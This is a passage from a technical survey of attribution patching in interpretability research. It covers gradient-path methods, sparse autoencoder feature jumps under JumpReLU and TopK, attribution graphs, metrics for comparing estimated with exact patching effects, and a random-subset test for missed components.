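The path begins at the original activation. At each step, the method finds the direction that most quickly reduces the squared difference between the model's current output and its output with the corrupted activation, then moves one unit in that direction. The score is the average gradient at the points along the path, multiplied by the full difference between the original and corrupted activations.

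The flat regions should contribute almost nothing to the exact integral, because the metric hardly changes there. With only five points, though, most of them may land in flat regions and miss the part where the metric changes. A path that avoids flat regions could help.

But the average gradient over the steep parts doesn't measure the effect of the patch. On the sigmoid from −8 to +8, if all the points fall where the slope is about 0.2, multiplying by the full distance of 16 gives 3.2, while the true change is 1. A correct integral along a bent path would multiply each gradient by the step taken at that point. The path would also have to end at the corrupted activation, which a fixed number of one-unit steps doesn't guarantee. EAP-GP is therefore better understood as a way to rank edges than as an estimate of Δ. It gives high scores to edges with a steep slope somewhere between the two prompts,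 which should reduce false negatives but risks more false positives.

Zhang, Dong and colleagues tested the method on six datasets with GPT-2 small, Medium and XL. They report circuits up to 17.7% more faithful than those from earlier gradient-based methods, depending on the dataset. They also report precision and recall comparable to or better than those of the earlier methods, measured against circuits that researchers had identified by hand. Each step needs one gradient to choose the next point and another for the scores, so the method takes about twice as many backward passes as EAP-IG for the same number of steps. As with EAP-IG, it is faster than patching the edges only if all edges share these passes.

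### Variation between prompts

Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2026) analyze the variance of EAP-IG, treating circuit discovery as a statistical estimation problem. *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports that they found the results unstable when the prompts or the method's settings change.

This kind of instability would exist even if every score were exact, because a component's effect differs from prompt to prompt. Suppose two edges have average effects of 0.10 and 0.08, and each effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.2. With 100 prompts, each average has a standard error of 0.02. If the two effects vary independently, the weaker edge will rank above the stronger one about a quarter of the time.

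Averaging over 10,000 prompts would almost eliminate this risk, but it wouldn't remove errors that recur across prompts. Repeating the analysis on random subsets of the prompts can therefore reveal an unstable ranking, but a stable ranking may still be wrong.

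## Sparse autoencoder features and discontinuous activations

Many studies patch the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of neurons, because features are usually easier to interpret. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), people rated the interpretability of both on a scale from 0 to 100, and randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, compared with 32.6 for randomly chosen neurons. But some SAEs switch their features on and off abruptly. Integrated gradients give the exact effect of a change only if the function has no jumps, so these features can cause errors even in methods that handle strong curvature well.

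### How an SAE selects its features

An SAE rewrites an activation vector x, such as the residual stream at one position, as

x = Σᵢ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Each vᵢ is a fixed unit vector, and fᵢ is the activation of feature i on the current input. The vector b is constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x not captured by the features. The encoder computes the activations from x, and the decoder multiplies each fᵢ by vᵢ and adds up the results. The SAEs in *Sparse Feature Circuits* have 64 times as many features as x has coordinates, but only a small share are active on any one token.

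The encoder first computes a score zᵢ for every feature, which is a linear function of x. A nonlinear rule then turns the scores into activations. Three rules are common:

| Rule | Activation | What happens when a feature switches on |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | z if z is positive, otherwise 0 | It rises gradually from 0 |
| JumpReLU | z if z is above the feature's threshold, otherwise 0 | It jumps from 0 to the threshold |
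| TopK | z if z is positive and among the k largest scores, otherwise 0 | It jumps from 0 to about the kth largest score |

### Two different gradients

Suppose we want to know how much a feature affects the metric M. Changing its activation from fᵢ to fᵢ′, its value in the source run, adds (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)vᵢ to the residual stream. The first-order estimate is therefore

g = (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)(∇M(x)·vᵢ)

The two forward passes give both activations exactly, including any jump between them. The gradient covers only the part of the model after the feature, so it never passes through the feature's encoder. Neurons patched after their activation function have the same advantage. The estimate also works for a feature that is inactive in the base run, because the direction vᵢ is the same whether or not the feature is active.

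The other calculation estimates how an earlier component affects a later feature. Researchers need this estimate to draw the connections between features. The path ends at the later feature's activation, so the gradient has to pass through that feature's encoder and selection rule. If the later feature is inactive in the base run, the gradient is zero, and so is the estimate.

Marks and colleagues use both calculations. Their score for an edge between two features multiplies the change in the earlier feature by the slope of the later feature and by the gradient of the metric. An edge into a feature that is active only in the source run therefore gets a score of zero, even if the feature's own score is large.

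### How well the gradient predicts a feature's effect on the metric

To compute the first kind of gradient, Marks and colleagues rewrite x inside the running model as the sum of its features, b, and ε. This leaves the value of x unchanged but lets the software calculate a derivative with respect to each feature.

The software computes ε by subtracting the reconstruction from x, so a change in a feature would change the reconstruction and ε by opposite amounts, and the derivative with respect to that feature would be zero. Marks and colleagues avoid this by treating ε as a constant in the backward pass. Gradients can then reach earlier layers only through the encoder, so they copy the gradient from the SAE's output directly to its input. Earlier components therefore receive the same gradient as in the original model.

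A simpler version is enough for a single SAE. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) adds the reconstruction to x and subtracts a copy that the backward pass treats as constant. The reconstruction and its copy cancel in the forward pass, but the gradient still reaches the features.

Marks and colleagues also treat the reconstruction error as a component that can be patched. The error accounts for 1% to 17% of the variance in their SAEs for Pythia-70M, depending on the layer. Removing the residual stream's error components from a circuit severely disrupted the model.

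Marks and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching on 30 prompts about subject–verb agreement, such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the verb has to agree with "athlete". Attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, where Nanda also found it unreliable for whole layers. Integrated gradients with ten steps improved the estimates considerably, so they used it for their circuits. The comparison consists of scatter plots and doesn't give the size of the improvement. Jumps in the encoder don't cause errors here, because integrated gradients interpolates the feature's activation, which comes after the encoder.

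*When Attribution Patching Lies* tests the HVP correction on features of the residual stream in GPT-2 small. The test uses 50 IOI prompts and about 2,500 features in each of two layers:

| Layer | Mean absolute error, attribution patching | Mean absolute error, HVP | Correlation with true effects, attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000048 | 0.000009 | 0.9999 |
| 9 | 0.000669 | 0.000097 | 0.9996 |

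The correction removes more than 80% of the error, but the error was already small. One feature, like one head's output, is usually a small part of the residual stream, so a linear approximation works well.

The paper describes these SAEs as JumpReLU, but the result doesn't show that the correction can handle jumps, because the test measures each feature's effect on the metric, which doesn't depend on the encoder's slope. The paper leaves the encoder's nonlinearity to future work.

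### A jump has no slope

If a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and changing an earlier component moves its pre-activation from 0.9 to 1.1, its activation jumps from 0 to 1.1. The gradient at 0.9 is zero, so a first-order approximation predicts no change.

Integrated gradients do hardly any better. The slope is 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.1. Using more steps only brings the estimate closer to 0.1. The missing 1.0 comes from the jump, which happens at a single point and has no slope to include in the average.

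| Rule | Change in score | True change in activation | Gradient | With second-order term | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 1.1 to 0.9 | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| ReLU | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| ReLU | 0.1 to −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The gradient also fails for ReLU, but integrated gradients are exact there because ReLU bends at zero without jumping.

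Second-order terms add nothing for either rule, because the second derivative is zero on both sides of the threshold. Dividing the path into steps doesn't help with JumpReLU either, because each step adds only slope and curvature terms, which don't include the jump. The earlier bounds on the remainder don't apply, because they assume the Hessian exists along the whole path.

A smaller intervention does not reduce the error either if it still crosses the threshold. Moving the score from 0.99 to 1.01 raises the activation by 1.01, while integrated gradients give an increase of 0.01, so the error is still 1 even though the step is ten times smaller than before. A smaller intervention helps only because it is less likely to cross a threshold.

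### TopK features depend on each other

In a TopK SAE, a feature can switch on even if its own score doesn't change. Suppose that k is 2 and three features have scores of 4.0, 3.0 and 2.9. The first two are active. An intervention then lowers the second score to 2.8, which puts the third feature in the top two:

| Feature | Score before | Score after | True change in activation | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
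| First | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 3.0 | 2.8 | −3.0 | −0.2 |
| Third | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |

The gradient describes the change correctly only as long as the same features stay selected. Here it captures almost none of it.

*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) measured how often this happens in real models. Each test used two SAEs on neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M or Pythia-160M. Li set one active feature in the first SAE to zero at one token position, recomputed the layer in between, and recorded the second SAE's activations.

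Zeroing one feature changed the selected set in 74–89% of cases across five pairs of public TopK SAEs. This is less surprising given that most of these SAEs select only 16 of 32,768 features, and the highest-scoring unselected feature is usually just below the cutoff.

When the set changed, the features that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73–84% of the squared change in activations. The activation of such a feature typically moved 6 to 10 times as far as its score. In a pair of ReLU SAEs, zeroing a feature switched others on or off in 69% of cases, but those features contributed only 5% of the squared change. Features therefore often switch on or off under both rules, but this causes large errors only when the activation jumps.

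Milder interventions changed the selected set less often. Reducing a feature by 10% changed it in 19–25% of cases. For these reductions, the median error of the gradient prediction was at most 2% of the true change, but the median could be this low even if the errors were large in a fifth of the cases.

### Predicting the scores first

The solution is to apply the gradient only to the smooth part of the calculation. A researcher can estimate the change in the score of every feature, active or inactive, and then apply the selection rule to the new scores. In the JumpReLU example, the predicted score is 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, which is above the threshold, so the predicted activation is also 1.1. Kramár and colleagues proposed the same order of steps for edges that end at a neuron.

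Li tested this for TopK and ReLU. The error in the next table is the length of the difference between the predicted and true changes in activations, divided by the length of the true change. A perfect prediction has an error of 0, and predicting no change has an error of 1.

| SAE pair | Keeping the original selection | Selecting again |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 1 and 2 | 0.803 | 0.073 |
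| TopK, Pythia-70M, layers 3 and 4 | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M, layers 6 and 7 | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| TopK, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| ReLU, Pythia-70M-deduped, layers 3 and 4 | 0.075 | 0.022 |

The last two rows use the same model and layers, but the error with the original selection is about ten times larger for TopK. The two pairs also differ in training and in how well they reconstruct the activations, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. Still, it is consistent with the small contribution of switching features in the ReLU pair.

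For TopK, the cutoff has to be recalculated along with the scores. Applying the old cutoff of 3.0 to the three-feature example would switch off the second feature without switching on the third. Li compared the old and recalculated cutoffs on the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4. Over interventions of three strengths, the median error was 0.516 with the old cutoff and 0.033 with the new one. JumpReLU should be simpler, because each feature has a fixed threshold and doesn't compete with the others. Li gives the corresponding formula but measures only TopK and ReLU.

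Integrated gradients miss a jump, but in this arrangement they have to predict only the change before it, which they do almost exactly. Li used them to predict the scores and then selected the features again. On TopK SAEs that Li had trained, using five gradient calculations per intervention instead of one reduced the median error from 0.017 to less than 0.00001.

The effect of zeroing several features together is harder to approximate, because the larger intervention makes the linear prediction of the scores less accurate. When Li zeroed all 16 active features in the Pythia-70M pair at layers 3 and 4, making a new selection from the predicted scores gave an error of 0.670, slightly worse than the 0.631 from keeping the original selection. Using integrated gradients and then making a new selection kept the error to at most 0.124.

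The linear method can be slower than exact recomputation. For 48 interventions at one position on an A100 graphics processor, exact recomputation took 2.93 milliseconds, while the linear method with a new selection took 10.3 milliseconds. Recomputation is therefore the better choice for someone who only wants the new activations in the next layer.

### The model's own activation does not jump

The jumps come from the SAE's description of the residual stream, while the stream changes smoothly. In the three-feature example, suppose the intervention moves the stream by −0.2v₂. The reconstruction changes by a much larger amount, −3.0v₂ + 2.9v₃. Since the features and the reconstruction error must add up to x, the error changes by 2.8v₂ − 2.9v₃, which cancels most of the jump.

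A prediction can therefore describe the features more accurately and the model's output less accurately. Li tested this on subject–verb agreement with the same Pythia-70M pair. Each test inserted the predicted activations into the model, kept the reconstruction error at its old value, and compared the resulting change in the logit difference with the true one:

| Prediction | Mean absolute error in logit difference |
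|---|---|
| Keeping the original selection | 0.146 |
| No change at all | 0.237 |
| Selecting again | 0.285 |

Selecting again did worst because it included the jumps in the feature activations but not the opposite change in the reconstruction error ε. Even using the exact feature activations would cause this problem if ε were held fixed. The result comes from one task and one pair of SAEs, but the cancellation follows from the definition of ε, so it should also occur with other tasks and SAEs.

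The same problem affects predictions that cross more than one layer. Li predicted features two layers later in two ways. The first converted the change into features at the middle layer and decoded it again, with an error of 0.884 using the original selection and 0.999 using a new one. The second carried the change through both layers in the residual stream and applied an encoder only at the end, with an error of 0.053. Converting to features at the middle layer discards the change in the reconstruction error, which the next layer would have used.

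To find which features an intervention switches on or off, a researcher should predict the scores and repeat the selection. To predict the output, it is better to work in the residual stream without the encoder, as the ordinary estimate of a feature's effect on the metric does.

### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed a method for mapping how features affect each other. They replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network of sparse features trained to approximate the MLPs. They then use this replacement model to build an attribution graph for a prompt, which shows the features involved and how strongly they are connected. They used the method to study simple behaviours of an 18-layer language model.

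Even with the MLPs replaced, the connections between features are still nonlinear because they pass through attention and layer normalization. According to *Paper of the Day*, a short summary of the work, the method therefore freezes the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values on the prompt. A feature's direct contribution to a later feature's score is then the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a constant.

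Freezing the attention weights, like applying the AH-rule, leaves out a feature's effect on where later heads attend. On IOI, a graph with frozen attention can show which name a head copies, but not why the head attended to it. A later Anthropic paper, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), explains attention patterns by the interactions between features and adds this information to the graphs.

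Attribution graphs also omit inactive features. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer*, which builds these graphs, computes the direct effects of only input tokens, error terms and features with nonzero activations, so a feature that an intervention would switch on doesn't appear as a source of effects.

This is reasonable if the graph only has to explain how the model produced its current activations. Predicting the effect of an intervention is harder. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and a score of 1.1, to which feature A contributes 0.9 and feature B contributes 0.2. The graph correctly attributes less than a fifth of the score to B. But removing B lowers the score to 0.9, which switches the feature off and reduces its activation from 1.1 to 0. Removing A reduces the activation by the same amount, even though A contributes much more to the score, because the score exceeds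 the threshold only when both A and B are present.

Li's measurements give some idea of how large the errors from such changes can be, but they are not a direct test of *Circuit Tracing* because Li used SAEs instead of transcoders and didn't freeze the attention weights. For a particular graph, the safest check is to intervene on its features and run the model again. The *circuit-tracer* tool lets users set features to any value and observe how the output changes.

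## How closely the estimates match real interventions

On a small enough model, a researcher can patch every component and compare each true effect Δ with its estimate g. In an early comparison of this kind, attribution patching estimates correlated only weakly with the true effects, while in later ones most of the important components ranked near the top by estimate. The results differ partly because the comparisons used different measures, and the same estimates can score well on one measure and badly on another.

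### Measures of agreement

Suppose a model has five components, and the gradient is right about all of them except B:

| Component | True effect | Estimate | True rank | Estimated rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.01 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.30 | 5 | 4 |

The common measures of agreement give these results:

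| Measure | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Strength of the linear relation between estimates and true effects | 0.98 |
| Kendall's τ | Share of pairs in the right order minus share in the wrong order | 0.40 |
| Top-2 recall | Share of the true top two that are also in the estimated top two | 50% |
| Median relative error | Median of each error divided by the true effect | 0% |
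| Summed relative error | Sum of absolute errors divided by sum of absolute true effects | 14% |
| False-negative rate, cut-off 0.8 | Share of components with true effects above the cut-off whose estimates are below it | 50% |
| Cost of verified recall, top two | Exact patches, in order of estimated size, until both have turned up | 5 |

The Pearson correlation is high because A's effect is much larger than those of the other four components. Across those four alone, the correlation is −0.79.

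Kendall's τ ignores effect sizes and weights every pair of components equally, so in a large model it depends mostly on the order of components that hardly matter. Suppose a method ranks the ten most important of 1,000 components first, in the correct order, and the other 990 randomly. Although a researcher could use this ranking to find the most important components, τ is only about 0.02. Spearman's rank correlation, which is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, has the same weakness.

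Top-k recall covers only the important components, but it doesn't reflect how far down the ranking a missed component falls. In the example, it would be 50% whether the estimates ranked B third or last. The false-negative rate depends so heavily on the cut-off that it means little without it. In the example, it is 50% at a cut-off of 0.8, 25% at 0.35, where C and D also count as important, and zero at 2.

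The median relative error is zero because the gradient is exact for four of the five components. The summed relative error gives more weight to large effects, but at 14% it still looks small, even though the estimates rank the second most important component last.

The cost of verified recall is the measure closest to the compute a researcher actually uses. In practice it also includes the passes that produce the estimates. But a single badly ranked component can determine the result. If a researcher wants the top 100 components, and 99 of them turn up within 150 patches but the last one ranks 40,000th, full recall takes 40,000 patches, while 90% recall takes fewer than 150.

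### A weak correlation but a good circuit

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced edge attribution patching (EAP) in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and tested it on circuits that other researchers had found by hand. The circuits were for IOI, Greater-Than and docstring completion, in which a small model completes the documentation of a Python function.

EAP ranks the edges by |g| and keeps the top k. Varying k gives an ROC curve that compares how many of the known circuit's edges EAP recovers with how many other edges it includes. The area under this curve was larger for EAP than for Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) on two of the three tasks, and on average. ACDC prunes edges according to their exact patching effects, so it takes much more computation. It did better than EAP on the remaining task when it used KL divergence as its metric.

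Syed and colleagues also compared the estimates with exact patching on the docstring task. R², the square of the Pearson correlation, was only 0.27. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took as a sign that attribution patching overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

The slope doesn't support that conclusion. For an ordinary least-squares line, the slope is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio is 0.531/0.52 = 1.02, and the estimates and the true effects had almost equal spreads. Swapping the two variables would give a slope of 0.27/0.531 = 0.51, which by the same reasoning would suggest that attribution patching makes effects look half as large as they are. When the spreads are nearly equal, a correlation of 0.52 gives a slope near one half in both directions.

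The evidence of overestimation is better for particular edges. Syed and colleagues took the edge furthest from the rest of the plot and gradually moved its activation from the clean value to the corrupted one. The logit difference followed a concave curve, whose slope decreases, so the slope at the clean activation overestimates the total change. Oddly, corrupting this edge slightly improved the model's performance, and EAP exaggerated the improvement. The other outlying edges also had concave curves.

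Errors like these have little effect on circuit recovery, which only requires EAP to give circuit edges larger scores than the rest. Overestimating the effect of an edge that belongs in the circuit keeps it there, and on IOI just six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. However, every large error lowers the correlation, including errors on edges that EAP correctly selected.

Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard. An edge counted as a mistake may be one the earlier researchers overlooked. The test also can't show whether EAP would work on a behaviour nobody has studied. On the docstring task, running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone, so exact patching was still useful after EAP had done most of the pruning.

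### The cost of verified recall in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues avoided the problem of imperfect circuits by using exact patching effects as their standard. They tested Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For growing values of K, they counted the forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest true effects.

The main tests used two prompt pairs with fairly clear-cut circuits. The tests on neurons used the Barcelona and Beijing prompts. The tests on attention components used the base prompt "When Michael and Jessica went to the bar, Michael gave a drink to" and a source prompt that changed the second "Michael" to "Ashley", so that no name occurred twice.

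They compared attribution patching with several ways of using exact patches more efficiently:

- patching components one at a time in random order
- patching fixed blocks of components together, then searching the blocks with the largest effects first
- grouping the blocks into larger blocks and searching these in the same way
- patching random sets of components, then comparing the sets that contain a given component with those that don't

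Attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any of these alternatives, and AtP\* did better still. Judging by the compute needed to reach 90% recall, the false negatives that AtP\* left on the two prompt pairs were a small minority of the important components. A short verified list is therefore safer for someone who wants most of the important neurons than for someone who needs all of them.

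These prompts may make the method look better than it is, because swapping one name or city changes only a small part of the computation. Kramár and colleagues therefore also tested a pair of unrelated passages from The Pile, a large collection of text. Attribution patching and AtP\* were only somewhat less effective on that pair. This suggests that the method doesn't need a carefully matched source prompt, but the evidence is tentative because it comes from only one such pair.

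Attribution patching also continued to do well when effects were averaged over many prompt pairs, both on indirect object identification (IOI) and on prompts where the next word is "a" or "an".

To compare whole curves with one number, they used a relative cost,

exp[Σ (1/K) log(C_K/K) / Σ (1/K)]

where both sums run over K and C_K is the cost of finding the top K components. A method that knew the right order in advance would need K patches and have a relative cost of 1. The weight 1/K gives the range from 1 to 10 roughly the same influence as the range from 100 to 1,000.

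This choice penalizes methods that need a lot of compute before verification begins. Attribution patching needs the equivalent of about 4 forward passes, and GradDrop adds about 37 in Pythia-12B. If both rankings were perfect, finding the top component would take 5 passes without GradDrop and 42 with it. Finding the top 1,000 would take 1,004 and 1,041, a difference of less than 4%. AtP\* can therefore have a worse relative cost than attribution patching with only the query and key correction, even though GradDrop prevents some false negatives. Kramár and colleagues advise looking at the full curves for this reason.

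The study compares only ranks, so it is little help to someone who wants to use g to estimate the size of an effect. It also gives no count of false positives and no single false-negative rate. The main tests all used the negative log-probability of the right answer as the metric. Kramár and colleagues suggest that attribution patching might do better with a logit difference, which is linear in the final logits.

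### Rankings of attention heads

*When Attribution Patching Lies* compares rankings of attention heads in models with up to 8 billion parameters. For each task, the paper averages each head's absolute scores over prompts, ranks the heads, and calculates Kendall's τ between the estimated and true rankings.

It also reports normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which gives more credit for correct items near the top of a list. The published values fit a version in which a head counts as correct if it is in the true top k and as wrong otherwise. This makes it possible to work out how many of the top heads attribution patching found:

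| Model and task | Number of heads | Kendall's τ | Found in top 5 | Found in top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 384 | 0.350 | 5 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 1,024 | 0.409 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 144 | 0.568 | 5 | 10 |
| Pythia-410M, Greater-Than | 384 | 0.582 | 5 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 208 | 0.650 | 4 | 10 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 144 | 0.687 | 5 | 9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 208 | 0.719 | 5 | 7 |

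A τ of 0.350 means the estimates put 67.5% of pairs in the right order, and a τ of 0.719 means 86%. But τ is a poor guide to whether a researcher will find the important heads. The estimates recovered the fewest of the top ten heads for the model and task with the highest τ, and nine of the ten for the combination with the lowest.

One step of HVP correction changed τ by at most 0.015, so it can't have moved many heads far in the overall ranking, even where it greatly reduced the median error. On Pythia-410M IOI, where a single step overshoots, the correction raised τ by 0.002 but reduced the number of top-five heads found from five to three.

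Averaging over prompts also makes the rankings look better than they are on individual prompts. On factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, the averaged estimates found all five of the top heads, but the same paper also reports top-5 recovery of 47.3% on this task. A single ranking can only give a multiple of 20%, so this figure is presumably an average over separate rankings for each prompt. The corresponding figure for Pythia-410M is 31.3%. Part of the shortfall on factual completion may come from the apparent mismatch between the gradient calculation and the reference patches. Even so, a ranking for a single prompt is likely to be less reliable than the results from averaged estimates suggest.

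### Head 11 in layer 4

The clearest false negative in these results is again head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, whose estimate on 50 IOI prompts was 4.4 times too small and put it 27th instead of 7th. In the same test, *When Attribution Patching Lies* reports how many of the true top k heads appeared in the estimated top k:

| k | Attribution patching | One-step HVP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
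| 15 | 93% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 100% |
| 26 | 96% | 100% |

At k = 26, the size of the published IOI circuit, a recall of 96% means that attribution patching found 25 of the true top 26 heads. That looks almost perfect, but the missing head is the seventh most important in the model. It must be head 11 in layer 4, because its estimate ranks 27th. The single misses at k = 15 and k = 20 must also be this head.

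Whether this error matters depends on how many heads the researcher checks by patching. Patching the 20 heads with the largest estimates would miss this head, but patching the top 30 would find it. An equally large underestimate would be harder to find among millions of neurons, because thousands of them could have estimates that fall between the underestimated neuron's estimate and its true effect.

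In this case, a top-10 recall of 80% means that attribution patching missed two of the ten most important heads, but the NDCG for the same model and task implies that it missed none. The two calculations may use different IOI prompts, or one of them may contain a mistake. Either way, the head's estimate is far too small on the 50 prompts, but its exact rank may differ on other IOI prompts.

### Whether better scores give better circuits

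A more accurate estimate of each edge's effect should help a researcher choose the right edges, but a circuit test replaces many edges at once, and the effects of individual edges don't include the interactions between them.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) and the BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task provide common tests for methods that locate a behaviour within a model. Zhang and colleagues cite both, but caution that low error in estimating individual effects doesn't imply a faithful circuit.

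*When Attribution Patching Lies* also tested HVP on the two MIB measures it used to compare EAP and EAP-IG. The HVP scores treat each edge in isolation, so they should be closer to the true single-edge effects. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under a curve of recovered performance against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's, and lower is better. The paper gives these results, where MCQA is a set of multiple-choice questions and ARC-Easy a set of school science questions:

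| Model and task | CPR: EAP | EAP-IG | HVP, five steps | CMD: EAP | EAP-IG | HVP, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 0.0352 | 0.0321 | 0.0253 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 0.0407 | 0.0192 | 0.0176 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MCQA | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0.0857 | 0.0703 | 0.0270 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 0.0445 | 0.0541 | 0.0544 |
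| Gemma-2-2B, MCQA | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 0.0705 | 0.0779 | 0.0509 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ARC-Easy | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 0.0368 | 0.0433 | 0.0168 |

Five-step HVP beats the other two methods on both measures in five of the six settings. Using five steps instead of one improves the CPR in all six settings and the CMD in four. On balance, better single-edge scores seem to give better circuits.

The exception is Gemma-2-2B on IOI, where EAP-IG has by far the highest CPR and plain EAP has the lowest CMD, even though plain EAP is probably the least accurate of the three for single edges. EAP-IG also has a higher CPR than one-step HVP in three of the six settings, possibly because its scores include interactions between components.

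A circuit can have a high CPR without resembling the model. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would score 1, and most of the values in the table are higher. Selecting edges for CPR uses signed scores, so it can leave out edges that push the model towards the wrong answer, and the resulting circuit can outperform the full model. The CMD is more relevant for explaining what the whole model does.

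The comparison doesn't include circuits built from exact single-edge effects, which would show how much improvement is still possible. In the IOI tests by Hanna and colleagues, such circuits were clearly more faithful than those built with EAP or EAP-IG, so errors in the estimates can make circuits noticeably worse.

Small improvements in average error don't always improve the ranking of single components. In tests on IOI with Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues compared rules for choosing which heads to patch exactly. One rule lowered the mean absolute error by 11% compared with patching the heads with the largest estimates, but top-ten recall fell from 99.2% to 97.0%. The average error can fall because the estimates for many unimportant heads improve, even if an important head drops out of the top ten.

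### Results by component type

The most accurate estimates for large models are for MLP neurons. Zhang and colleagues patched every neuron in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, one at a time, and found a summed relative error of 1.4–1.8% for plain attribution patching on IOI, factual completion and subject–verb agreement. For Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on the same tasks, the error was below 2% in four of the six combinations of model and task, and patching the 16 neurons with the largest estimates brought it below 2% in the other two.

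Patching a few hundred of the 14,336 neurons in each Gemma layer, starting with those with the largest estimates, recovered nearly all of the ten largest effects. Very few of the most important neurons in those layers can therefore have been serious false negatives.

These percentages are lower than the 4–6% median errors that *When Attribution Patching Lies* found for neurons after the activation function. The two aren't directly comparable, though, because a summed error mostly reflects the neurons with large effects.

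The next table collects results for ordinary attribution patching, including some from earlier comparisons:

| Components | Models | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | Small docstring model | R² | 0.27 | Syed and colleagues |
| Attention components and neurons | Pythia-410M to Pythia-12B | Cost of verified recall | Lower than for the alternatives based on exact patching | Kramár and colleagues |
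| Head outputs | GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B | Kendall's τ | 0.35 to 0.72 | *When Attribution Patching Lies* |
| Head outputs | GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-2B | Median relative error | 4.1% to 7.4% | *When Attribution Patching Lies* |
| Neurons after the activation function | Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B | Median relative error | 4.3% and 6.2% | *When Attribution Patching Lies* |
| Neurons | Gemma-2-9B | Summed relative error | 1.4% to 1.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
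| Neurons | Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B | Summed relative error | Below 2% in four of six tests | Zhang and colleagues |
| MLP layer outputs | Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B | Pearson correlation | 0.006 to 0.910 | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M | Median relative error | 42.1% and 45.4% | *When Attribution Patching Lies* |
| SAE features | GPT-2 small | Pearson correlation | 0.9996 to 0.9999 | *When Attribution Patching Lies* |

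Qwen3-32B is the largest model in these tests, but its results cover neurons in only three layers, with 10 to 40 prompts per task. Pythia-12B is the largest model in which researchers compared rankings across all layers. For attention head outputs, the largest model in the table is Llama-3.1-8B, though *When Attribution Patching Lies* also measured top-5 errors in Gemma-2-9B.

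## Finding missed components and correcting the rest

Verifying the top-ranked components removes false positives there, but the components further down still have only estimated effects. One of them may be a serious false negative, and thousands of others may have slightly wrong estimates. Patching many low-ranked components together can bound the size of any false negatives, and measuring a few components exactly can show what the smaller errors have in common.

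### Patching random subsets

Kramár and colleagues propose a diagnostic that gives an upper limit on the largest effect AtP\* has missed:

1. Rank the components with AtP\* and set aside the top K, which was 1,024 in their tests.
2. Draw a random subset of the remaining components, including each one with a small probability p, such as 0.01 or 0.03.
3. Patch the whole subset in one forward pass and record the change in the metric. With many prompt pairs, use a randomly chosen pair each time.
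4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for m runs.
5. For each component, take the average change in the runs that patched it and subtract the average change in the runs that didn't.

Each of the other components is as likely to appear in one group of runs as in the other, so the difference d in step 5 estimates the component's own effect. Every run provides information about every component.

The estimate is noisy, so the last step is a statistical test. It starts from the hypothesis that the component's effect is at least θ, and asks whether the data are strong enough to reject this. The test is Welch's t-test, which compares two averages when the groups differ in size and spread. If s is the standard error of d, the smallest θ that the test rejects is

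|d| + t·s

where t is about 2.33 for 99% confidence. The limit for the whole set is the largest of these values. Testing many components requires no further correction, because the researcher concludes that nothing large is missing only if every single test rejects.

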